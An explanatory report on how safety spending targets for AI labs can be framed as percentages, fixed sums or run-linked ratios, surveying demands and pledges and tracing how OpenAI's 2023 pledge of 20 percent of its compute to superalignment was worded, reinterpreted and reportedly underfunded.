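# Percentages or fixed sums: how to set targets for AI safety spending while AI investment grows

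## What is a safety resource target, and which forms can it take?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, often called labs, spend a great deal on computing power and devote a smaller part of it to safety work, meaning research and testing that make the models less likely to cause harm. People who think this part is too small often ask for a safety resource target, a stated amount of computing power or money that a developer is to devote to safety work. A percentage target is a share of a total that changes over time, a fixed-sum target is an absolute amount, and a run-linked target is a ratio to the computing power used in one particular training run. All three can equal the same amount when they are set and then diverge as the lab grows, changes what it uses its chips for, or reorganizes.

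The demands come from scientists, watchdogs and AI company employees, and legislators could make them binding. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). Watchdogs list what labs ought to do and grade them on it. In July 2026, over 1,300 people at frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Their request concerned the speed of research rather than the share of resources spent on safety. The Institute for Progress, the think tank behind that analysis, wants policymakers to give companies incentives to move resources out of risky automated research,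 once that research passes a set threshold, and into safety research or wider use of existing AI.

A numerical target appeals to all these people because an outsider who can't judge the quality of a lab's safety research can still compare 3 percent with 20 percent, and can ask other labs for the same figure. It is also easier to check whether a company has kept a promise to spend a specific amount than a promise to take safety seriously.

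### What compute is and how people count it

The resource most often at issue is compute, which means computing capacity or its use over time. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 AI chips that would match a lab's mix of hardware. It estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million of these at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. If 1.7 million H100s ran around the clock for a year, their use would total about 15 billion chip-hours.

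Chip-hours are what a lab rents and schedules. Operations, the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs (specialists write FLOP, for floating point operations), describe the work that gets done. For a training run there are two ways to reach the count, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains: from the design of the model and the amount of training data, or from the hardware and the time it ran. Dollars are the third unit, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, join all three in one formula:

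cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Dividing a run's total operations by the speed each chip actually reaches gives the chip-hours needed, and multiplying those by the price per chip-hour gives the cost. A run of 10^25 operations on chips with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second needs about 9 million chip-hours at a utilization of 0.3. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $19 million. At a utilization of 0.1, the same run needs 28 million chip-hours and costs $56 million.

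Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than large production runs because of waiting time, failed jobs and debugging. Safety work consists largely of experiments, so a safety team with 10 percent of a lab's compute dollars probably performs less than 10 percent of its operations. The same percentage is therefore a different target in dollars than in operations.

One reason to set a safety target in compute rather than money is that money doesn't buy chips on demand. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, has consistently had more customer demand than compute, and usually pays more per unit for capacity at short notice. In a company like that, a safety team with a budget but no claim on the chips has to wait behind paying customers.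 Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, wrote after he resigned in 2024 that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" (Fortune, 2024).

Another reason is that some researchers expect AI systems to do much of the safety research themselves, in which case compute would take the place of staff. A commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, the announcement of one of the watchdog sites, remembered members of Leike's team talking about their compute as something to keep available for automated safety research. That is one person's recollection, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it.

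Compute is also fairly easy to count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the usual source for the point that compute is detectable and quantifiable, and Gan cites it for this.

### Where a lab's compute goes, and which bill pays for it

A lab uses compute in four main ways: to run experiments, to carry out the final training runs that produce its released models, to answer customers' requests with finished models, and to run its own models internally, for instance to write code. In Denain and Wu's classification, experiments include trials of new ideas at various scales, the generation of synthetic data (training material that models produce) and the training of models that the company never releases. Experiments and final training runs together make up research compute, while inference compute covers running finished models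 for customers and staff. Final training runs attract most of the public attention but take only a minority of research compute in the three companies that Denain and Wu examined.

Safety work competes with everything else for the same chips. Anthropic, in a passage that Gan quotes, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Every extra unit of compute for safety therefore leaves less for customers or for research on more capable models.

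Capital spending, compute bills and research spending are easy to confuse. Capital spending pays for data centers, chips and other equipment that lasts for years, and cloud companies do most of it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A lab's compute bill is what it pays for computing in a given year. Anthropic's came to $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Research spending overlaps with the compute bill, but it also includes salaries and leaves out the cost of serving customers. Tom's Hardware traces Anthropic's compute costs to three lines of its accounts: cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing.

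Headlines tend to feature another figure, the total value of a lab's contracts for the coming years. Mint, in *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, gives $900.9 billion for Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, about half due through 2030. One percent of the full amount is $9 billion, while one percent of the half-year compute bill is about $90 million. Anyone who asks for "one percent of what Anthropic spends on compute" has to say which of the two they mean.

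Capital spending and the compute bill may also be hard to separate. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans to set up its own data centers, and a lab that owns its buildings and chips pays a large sum at the start and little rent afterwards. Accountants deal with this by amortizing, or spreading the purchase price over the equipment's useful life. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) applies the same method to single models, assigning each a portion of the hardware's price, and compares the result with the training run's cost at cloud rental rates.

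### Three formulas

Write S for the amount that a lab owes to safety work. A percentage target is

S(t) = s × B(t)

where s is the share and B(t) is the base, the total of which one takes the percentage, in period t. A fixed-sum target is simply

S = A

with A an amount of money or compute that stays put whatever happens to the company. A run-linked target is

S = r × C(i)

where C(i) is the compute of training run i and r is the ratio that the lab has promised.

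A hypothetical lab uses 100 units of compute this year: 35 for experiments, 10 for one final training run, 45 for customers and 10 for internal use. A target of 10 percent of all compute, a fixed sum of 10 units and a run-linked target with r = 1 would all require 10 units. If the lab's total doubled to 200 units next year and its final run took 15, the percentage target would require 20 units, the fixed sum still 10, and the run-linked target 15.

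Some pledges stated as percentages are really fixed sums. If the lab pledges "10 percent of the compute we hold today", the base is B(0), which never changes, so S = s × B(0) = 0.10 × 100 = 10 units this year and every later year. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" is of this type. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the labs' commitments, observed in 2024 that it "may be quite little in 2027" and wondered why people thought it a big commitment. If the base is instead updated over time, the amount pledged changes with it. In Gan's model compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share provides twice as much compute after half a year without anyone raising the target.

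### Six details that every target has to settle

If the invented lab announces that it will spend "10 percent of our compute on safety", the announcement leaves six questions open, and the answers can make the promise many times larger or smaller.

Start with what counts as safety work. It doesn't sit in one place but turns up under all four uses:

| Use | Units | Of which arguably safety work |
|---|---|---|
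| Experiments | 35 | 3 (the safety team's research) |
| Final training run | 10 | 1 (training the model to refuse dangerous requests) |
| Serving customers | 45 | 4 (filters that scan traffic for misuse) |
| Internal use | 10 | 1 (monitoring of the lab's own AI agents) |
| Total | 100 | 9 |

The lab spends 3 percent on a narrow definition, far short of its promise, but 9 percent on a broad one, which almost meets the promise without the lab changing anything. Even the 3 units are debatable because, as Gan notes, legitimate safety research can also make models more capable.

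A percentage target also depends on its base. Ten percent of all the lab's compute is 10 units, ten percent of its research compute is 4.5 units, and ten percent of its final training run is 1 unit. With research compute as the base and the broad definition of safety work, the lab could cut its safety work in half and still meet the target. The base could also be revenue, in which case the target would change with sales rather than compute.

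Whether a percentage target grows with a lab's compute depends on when the lab measures the base. A lab that promises 10% of its compute to safety when it has 100 units will owe 20 units once its compute doubles, if it measures the base again each year. If it uses the base from the day of the announcement, it will still owe 10.

A target also needs a period, since ten units a year is four times as much as ten units over four years. With a four-year target, the lab may not want to spread the units evenly. If its compute doubles every year, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth, it can wait until the fourth year and meet the whole target with 1.25 percent of that year's compute. Safety researchers would then get none of the ten units for the first three years.

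Who receives the resources matters as much as the amount. The lab could reserve the 10 units for a named safety team, let any team that does relevant work draw on them, or give some to researchers outside the company. A team with its own reservation can plan an experiment that lasts for months, while a team that has to apply for each job can have its requests refused. Someone on Leike's team told TechCrunch that its requests were often refused. If the lab promises compute to a named team, it also has to specify what happens to that compute if the team no longer exists.

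The last detail is who checks whether the lab meets the target. The lab can publish its own tally, or it can let an auditor, a regulator or the cloud company that rents it chips look at the records. Gan writes that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training or inference, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder. The invented lab's cloud provider could therefore confirm that the total was 100 units and that serving models to customers and staff took roughly 55. To find out whether safety work took 3 units or 9, the checker would need to see the lab's list of projects and be free to disagree with how the lab had sorted them.

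## Which targets have been demanded or promised so far?

People who ask labs to set a safety spending target have mostly asked for a percentage, while the companies and governments that have promised money or chips have mostly promised a fixed sum. The demands range from a tenth of a developer's funds to a third of its research budget. By comparison, the computing that Nvidia gives British safety researchers each year is worth about what Anthropic spends on compute in a day.

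### A third of the research budget

The demand for a third dates from 24 October 2023, a week before the first international AI Safety Summit in Britain. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, had made it with a Nobel laureate and more than a dozen academics. They addressed it to both governments and companies. According to The Decoder, their preprint was titled *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. The final version, published in *Science* in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, kept the figure (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023).

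Bengio and colleagues give one reason for the size of the share, that a third would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". The comparison is loose, because a company that divides its research budget between safety and capabilities alone, and gives safety a third, still spends twice as much on capabilities. The two are equal only if another third goes to other work. The rest of their argument supports more safety research but doesn't fix an amount. They estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, and they argue that training bigger models won't solve the open problems, so researchers have to work on them directly. They also admit that nobody knows whether technical work can solve these problems in time.

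Their definition of safety work is broad. It includes research on overseeing models that are good at producing false but convincing output, on how models behave in unfamiliar situations, and on their inner workings. It also includes reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities and defending against misuse. Companies would do some of this anyway, since a model that breaks down in unfamiliar situations is hard to sell. A target of one third under this definition could therefore require less new work than it seems to.

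Bengio and colleagues leave most of the other details open. They don't specify whether the "AI R&D budget", which is the base for the target, includes the chips for a final training run. They also set no base date or period, although the natural reading is a share of each year's budget. They suggest that governments use grants, prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product before it exists. They want outside auditors in the labs to look for dangerous capabilities, not to check the accounts.

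Still, the demand is large on almost any reading. Gan calculates that at least 73 percent of one frontier lab's compute spending in 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. If the same share holds for Anthropic, a third of its compute spending on everything else in the first half of 2026 comes to about $2.2 billion, not counting salaries.

A second call to spend a third on safety came from the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, which scientists from China and the West held at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley published their statement on 31 October 2023 in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The signatories want leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research spending to safety, and governments to fund academic and nonprofit research "in at least the same proportion". They don't explain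 why they chose a third. Six of the 19 signatories, Bengio among them, also co-wrote the *Science* paper, so the two calls are better read as one demand than as two independent ones.

The dialogue's second meeting, in Beijing, repeated the one-third minimum, as Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of the Beijing organization Concordia AI report in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The signatories at these meetings included the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and, in a personal capacity, ByteDance's head of research. However, a personal signature doesn't commit a company's budget. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, participants later asked developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems won't cross agreed red lines, which a spending figure can't show. The Beijing meeting had named five red lines, including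 deception and help with weapons.

### Ten to twenty percent in China

According to Zhou, Ng and Tse, the idea of a minimum share for safety was almost absent from Chinese debate before late 2023. It then gained support among a small circle of influential experts, who proposed lower figures than the international statements did. Kai-Fu Lee (an investor who founded the AI company 01.AI), Zhang Yaqin (a Tsinghua University dean and former president of Baidu) and Zhang Hongjiang (the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI) each backed a minimum of between 10 and 20 percent of staff or funding.

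Yicai, a Chinese business news service, reports that Zhang Yaqin asked developers at the China Development Forum in Beijing to put 10 percent of their funds into the study of risk. He and Zhang Hongjiang had both signed the Ditchley statement, which set a minimum of one third of the research budget. The two targets would be equal for a company that spends 30 percent of its funds on research. AI developers tend to spend a much larger portion on research, so 10 percent of all funds is a lower target for them. Zhang Yaqin may have thought that Chinese companies would accept a tenth but reject a third.

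He argues for acting now because, in his view, risk grows in stages. At present, he says, most models produce errors and false information inside software. The danger increases once people connect AI to robots, drones and the human brain, and again once they use it widely in finance and the military. This supports starting early, but it doesn't show why the target should be 10 percent rather than 5 or 30.

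The Chinese figures also mix staff and chips, which don't substitute for each other. A company could hire enough safety researchers to reach 10 percent of its staff and then leave them without chips. Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, already claims that nearly 20 percent of its technical staff for large models work on ethics, but Zhou, Ng and Tse couldn't verify this.

In a model AI law, an unofficial draft meant to influence legislators, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences instead propose tax credits for safety and governance work. The state would share the cost of whatever safety work a company reports, and the company would decide how much to do. This avoids the need to justify a particular percentage, but it gives companies a reason to describe more of their work as safety.

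### A quarter of all compute

The July 2026 letter on pacing automated AI research did not ask for any share of resources to go to safety. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dragan is also an author of the paper that asked for a third. In September, Amodei published an essay arguing, in Gan's summary, that labs should use the time gained from slower development for safety research.

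About a week after the letter, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy scenarios, put numbers on the idea in *How to pace the US frontier*. It proposes that the US government require each frontier company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that the company publishes. At most 5 percent would remain for everything else, including training, experiments and the company's internal use of its own models for research. The group gives both minimums as examples, calls its proposals tentative and says it drew them up in "the better part of a week".

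At the invented lab with 100 units of compute, this would raise customers' share from 45 units to at least 70. The safety team would go from 3 units to 25 if the lab published its work, and all other research and internal use would shrink from 52 units to 5.

The group supports the customer minimum because companies can keep earning revenue while they do less research on stronger models. Its reason for the safety minimum is weaker. Either minimum alone could slow frontier development if the government set it high enough, and the group combines them to balance feasibility and safety. The group doesn't show that safety researchers need 25 percent rather than 15.

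The starting figure has a much clearer justification. The group would begin at about 5 percent, which it considers low enough that little would go wrong even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. The supporters of a third don't address how badly the rule might fail. Auditors and companies could work out the rules at the starting level, and the government could raise the minimum once the arrangement produced safety results without too much progress on capabilities. In the meantime, the group wants pilots at 5 to 20 percent.

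The group also assumes that published safety research will help capabilities to some extent, by as much as an extra 5 percent of compute would. Capability research would therefore have the equivalent of 10 percent. Gan's model allows a rough estimate of the effect. It starts from a lab that gives half its compute to capability research, and it assumes that the pace of that research rises with the square root of its compute:

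new pace ÷ old pace = √(10 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.45

Capability research would move at a little under half its former speed, while safety compute would rise to five times the 5 percent in Gan's starting allocation. The speed estimate depends heavily on the assumption that research speed scales with the square root of compute. If it were proportional to compute, it would fall to a fifth of its former level.

The AI Futures Project specifies more of the six details than anyone else who has demanded a percentage. The safety minimum would be a percentage of all of a company's compute, so it would grow with the company. Companies could use the safety compute themselves or donate it to outside nonprofits. Third-party auditors with employee-like access would check the allocation, and they would enforce publication so that they don't have to judge which projects count as safety. The strict minimums would start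 roughly when AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Group members' median forecasts for that point fall between 2027 and 2030. How long the minimums would last depends on China, since the group thinks the United States could slow down alone for about a year at most.

The group would prefer a ceiling on the risk that each company may create, as estimated by independent assessors. It proposes these compute minimums instead because outsiders can check them more easily.

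### Fixed sums

On 14 October 2026, Nvidia promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years, or $50 million a year, for work on the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained that "AI capability and safety must advance together", as quoted in CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. Taken literally, that would call for setting safety spending as a percentage of capability spending, but Nvidia's yearly amount will stay the same however much the industry spends on capability.

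At $2 per chip-hour, $50 million buys 25 million chip-hours, enough to run about 2,850 chips around the clock for a year. OpenAI had roughly 600 times as many chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimate. At $4 per chip-hour the gift would cover only half as many chips, so its size depends on the price that Nvidia and its British cloud partners use to value it. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia To Invest £2 Billion In UK Firms Including Wayve, Revolut* reports that Nvidia also plans to invest $2.7 billion in British AI companies, including $500 million in the self-driving company Wayve. The whole five-year gift is half the size of the Wayve investment, though Nvidia would get shares in return for the investment.

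Nvidia has specified the period and the recipients. Most of the computing will go to the wider British safety and security research community and some to three university groups. It is less clear what counts as safety work. The Oxford-led group develops ways for AI systems to learn and adapt alongside people, and the group at University College London explores new open-source model designs. Either project could make AI safer, but also more capable.

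Two older funds are much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023, the same week the scientists asked for a third. The four companies and several philanthropists contributed more than $10 million to fund outside researchers who test and evaluate advanced models. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million, about $20 million, for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Its backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, public bodies and charities.

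Anthropic's compute cost about $2 million an hour in the first half of 2026. The initial AI Safety Fund would have paid for about five hours of that compute, and the initial Alignment Project for about ten. The comparison makes the older fund look a little too small, because the companies spent far less in 2023. Anthropic is also only one of several donors. Both funds pay researchers outside the labs, which a percentage of a lab's own budget may not do.

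OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then is also a fixed sum, and a much larger one. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has promised billions of dollars, though the money is for health research as well as work on AI risks. None of these promises or demands ties the amount to a particular training run.

### Working back from the risk

None of the figures for labs comes from an estimate of how much safety spending the risk would justify. The economist Jones made such an estimate for society as a whole in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). The calculation starts from the value American policymakers put on a life, about $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the danger lies in the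 next two decades, spreading that amount over 20 years gives about 5 percent of GDP a year. As a check, Jones notes that the country gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

Five percent of American GDP is over a trillion dollars, many times what any lab spends on compute. The result depends on how well the spending works, so if the spending removes only half of the risk, only half the amount is justified. The result also leaves open who should pay. Gan notes that Jones ends by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on, should fund safety research. Revenue from such a tax would rise and fall with chip sales, much like a percentage target, but chip buyers would pay it and somebody other than the labs could decide how to spend it.

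The table gives the six details for the main demands and promises, with "open" for any detail that the people behind them have not settled.

| Target | What counts | Base and base date | Period | Who receives it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a third (Bengio and colleagues) | Technical safety, bias, testing, defenses, ethical use | AI research budget; date open | Open | Open for companies; grants and prizes from governments | Open |
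| At least a third (Ditchley statement, CHAI) | Alignment, robustness, human control | AI research spending; date open | Open | Developers' own research; academics and nonprofits for public money | Open |
| 10 percent (Zhang Yaqin, in Yicai) | Study of risk | Developers' funds; date open | Open | Open | Open |
| At least 25 percent, starting at about 5 (AI Futures Project) | Published safety research | All compute, updated as it grows | Strict version from full automation of coding; pilots now | Company teams or outside nonprofits | Third-party auditors |
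| $50 million a year (Nvidia) | Safety and security of AI agents | None | Five years | British researchers | Cloud partners can see usage |
| Over $10 million at launch (AI Safety Fund) | Testing and evaluation of advanced models | None | Open | Outside researchers | The fund's managers |
| £15 million at launch (Alignment Project) | Alignment research | None | Set by each grant | Outside researchers | UK AI Security Institute |

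## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute?

OpenAI's 2023 promise, as first worded, was a fixed sum. Journalists, US senators and OpenAI's own leaders soon began to describe it as a fifth of the company's compute without giving a date, which is a far larger promise for a company that keeps growing. OpenAI has also changed its account of what the compute was for, and it closed the team most people associated with the promise within a year of announcing that team.

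### The wording of July 2023

OpenAI made the promise on 5 July 2023 in a post titled *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The company gave itself four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, which it thought might arrive within the decade.

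The promise appears twice in the post. When introducing the team near the top, OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and added that it expected "many teams to contribute". The first passage suggests that the compute belonged to the new team, but the second lets other teams use it too if they work on the same problem.

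Both passages apply the 20 percent to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Neither explains what counts as "secured", how the company would spread the compute over the four years, or who would check that it kept the promise.

That summer, Leike told Rob Wiblin, host of a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that the 20 percent was a share of all the compute OpenAI had access to at the time plus everything it had ordered. The promise was therefore for more than a fifth of the chips then running, perhaps much more if OpenAI ordered as far ahead as Anthropic does now.

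Wiblin also raised with Leike a point some people had made, that compute grows every year, so 20 percent of the 2023 amount might turn out small next to later totals. Leike didn't dispute this, but he thought the right comparison was with what OpenAI had spent on alignment before, and by that measure the increase was much more than threefold. His answer is fair for 2023, but it doesn't address how the promise would compare with OpenAI's total compute in 2026 or 2027.

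Leike also told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". For instance, his team might develop a method, and another team that was good at large-scale work might then use much of the compute on it. When Wiblin asked what would happen if the 20 percent ran out, Leike was fairly confident that a good plan would get them more. He thought they would have "mostly won" if solving the problem only took asking for more chips.

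The team had a reason to spend the compute late, because it wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person and then run it on a very large scale. Leike told Wiblin that no existing method was ready for that yet. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he put the deadline at mid-2027. A schedule that started small and grew would therefore have made sense, but OpenAI didn't announce one.

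Retellings of the promise soon left out the base date. Leike himself wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post wrote of a fifth of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which seems to include future purchases. Wiblin told listeners at the start of his episode that OpenAI would give the project over 20 percent of its computational resources.

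### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. The company then told the rest of the team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other work. Days later, the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work.

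According to these people, the team had no reserved compute and drew on the regular compute budget, which OpenAI reviews every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra capacity, called "flex" compute inside the company. OpenAI's leadership routinely refused the team's requests for it, even though the team was far below the promised 20 percent. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

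One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never specified how to calculate the 20 percent. The team didn't know whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and most of the compute in the last.

The refused requests weaken any argument by OpenAI that the team needed little compute in its first year because nothing was ready to run at scale. In December 2023 the team published research on whether a weaker AI model can control a stronger one, but Kahn's source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

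The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said that the shortage went back to the team's start. If that source is right, Sutskever's absence only worsened a problem that OpenAI had created by not building the promise into its budget. The disagreement makes the main finding a little more credible, because it suggests that the sources weren't repeating an agreed story.

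All of them spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn, and neither did McGrew or Murati. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had replied publicly to Leike's complaints about safety at the company. They thanked him and then mostly described how OpenAI would test the models it was developing.

Almost two years later, in April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI. According to Tech Brew's summary from the same day, the team got only around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

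An older chip performs fewer operations in an hour, so if the 1 to 2 percent is a count of chips, the old hardware made the team's share of the computing work smaller still. Tech Brew doesn't specify the unit, or whether the percentage refers to OpenAI's compute in 2023 or to the larger amount it had by 2024. The New Yorker and Fortune may also have spoken to some of the same people, since few outside a group of 25 would know its allocation. Still, no one has publicly given a higher figure, including OpenAI, which is best placed to do so.

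### How much could 20 percent have meant?

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a lab has a capacity of 100 units in its first year, and that the capacity triples every year. Over four years the lab can use

100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 unit-years

where a unit-year is one unit of capacity running for a year. The lab has promised 20 percent of the compute it has secured in the first year.

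The first problem is that "compute" can mean chips or the work that chips do. If the lab sets aside a fifth of its chips for four years, safety researchers have 20 units every year, or 80 unit-years in total. If it promises a fifth of the work its chips do in one year, they get only 20 unit-years, which the lab may spread evenly over the four years or keep mostly for the end. Leike's definition also counts chips on order. For that case, the table assumes that the lab has already ordered every chip it will run in the second year, so the base is 300 units once the chips arrive.

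| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five units each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Little at first, most in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Twenty units each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| A fifth of chips in use or on order | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 200 | 5% |
| A fifth of each year's compute | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

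Most of the public seems to have understood the promise as the bottom row, which requires 40 times as much compute as the top row. OpenAI's wording doesn't support that reading unless the company had already ordered all the compute it would use until 2027. The row for twenty units each year is probably closest to the ordinary meaning of dedicating a fifth of the company's present compute to something for four years. Counting the purchase orders Leike mentioned would raise that figure.

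If the New Yorker's figure refers to compute in 2023, the team in this illustration received 1 or 2 units in its first year. That is less than the first-year amount in every row except the one that puts most of the compute in the last year. On that schedule, the lab could still keep its word by providing 17 units in the fourth year. This is 0.6 percent of that year's capacity, or what the whole lab uses in a little over two days.

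The figure looks different if it is a share of current compute. A team that kept a steady 2 percent while the lab grew would use 80 unit-years over the four years, as much as a team with 20 units each year. Even a steady 1 percent would use 40, twice what the lowest readings require. So an allocation that Kahn's sources considered a broken promise could have satisfied several readings of the promise by 2027, just because the company was growing. Nearly all of that compute would have come near the end, and OpenAI disbanded the team long before then.

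The team's allocation also does not show whether OpenAI is keeping the promise, because other teams could draw on the compute. Finding out would require a tally of all the compute OpenAI has spent on superintelligence alignment since July 2023.

### The wording of 2024

On 22 July 2024, five US senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked for something close to such a tally. In a letter to Altman, they asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" and what steps it was taking to do so. If it would not, they asked what percentage it was dedicating. They cited OpenAI's original post but left out the base date and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general. These changes made it easier for OpenAI to answer yes.

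Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). His letter still referred to the resources OpenAI had secured when it made the promise, though a reader who didn't know the original wording could easily miss that detail. He also maintained that OpenAI had always intended the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team.

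Altman posted a shorter version on 1 August, which Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024) reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 percent of "the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as something the company had said the previous July. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that he had reaffirmed the pledge.

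| Version | Base | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post, July 2023 | Compute secured by that date | Four years | Superintelligence alignment |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Compute OpenAI had secured | Multiple years | Safety work across the company |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources", no date | None | Safety work across the company |

Kwon was partly right about who was meant to receive the compute. OpenAI had written in 2023 that many teams would contribute, and Leike had told Wiblin the same well before any dispute. But those teams were supposed to work on one problem, the control of systems much smarter than people. The 2023 post describes the new team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on misuse, disinformation, bias and the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Under the 2024 wording, all of that existing work can count toward the 20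 percent.

At the invented lab with 100 units of compute, the safety team used 3 units, while all the work that one could describe as safety used 9. A change of purpose like OpenAI's would triple the lab's apparent safety spending without reallocating any compute. Some of the added work, such as filtering customers' requests, also grows automatically as the company gains customers.

The change in the base, by contrast, would have made the promise bigger, because Altman mentioned no date and a fifth of OpenAI's resources in August 2024 was more than a fifth of its resources in July 2023. In the illustration, the promise would come to 60 units in the second year, compared with at most 20 on the readings that exclude purchase orders. Altman probably didn't mean to enlarge it, since he presented his post as a repetition of the old promise. If so, the old base still applies, and his shorter wording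 made the promise sound bigger.

The original promise falls due in July 2027, when people can ask whether OpenAI has kept it, but a promise over "multiple years", or over no stated period, has no due date. Neither Kwon's passage on the pledge nor Altman's post gave a figure for the compute OpenAI had used for safety in the first year, which the senators would have needed to judge either version.

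### Where the promise stands in 2026

OpenAI's July 2023 post making the promise was still online in September 2026, with both passages intact and no note that the team no longer exists.

OpenAI also seems to have repeated the promise on a page about its safety standards. ConductAtlas, a monitoring service with no ties to OpenAI, has a copy of that page from 12 May 2026 in its record *Superalignment Research Commitment*. On the page, OpenAI describes the Superalignment team as though it still existed and writes that it is "committing 20% of our compute" to the problem. Taken literally, this is the most demanding version of the promise, because it has no base date and counts only work on superintelligence. Most likely, nobody updated the page. ConductAtlas notes that the document doesn't define how OpenAI measures the compute, what period the commitment covers, or how anyone could verify it.

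OpenAI's statements to the New Yorker that spring don't fit with such a commitment. When the magazine asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety, meaning preventing catastrophes that could end humanity, a representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. Altman said that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". If "safety-adjacent" work counts, the definition is even wider than the one he gave in 2024.

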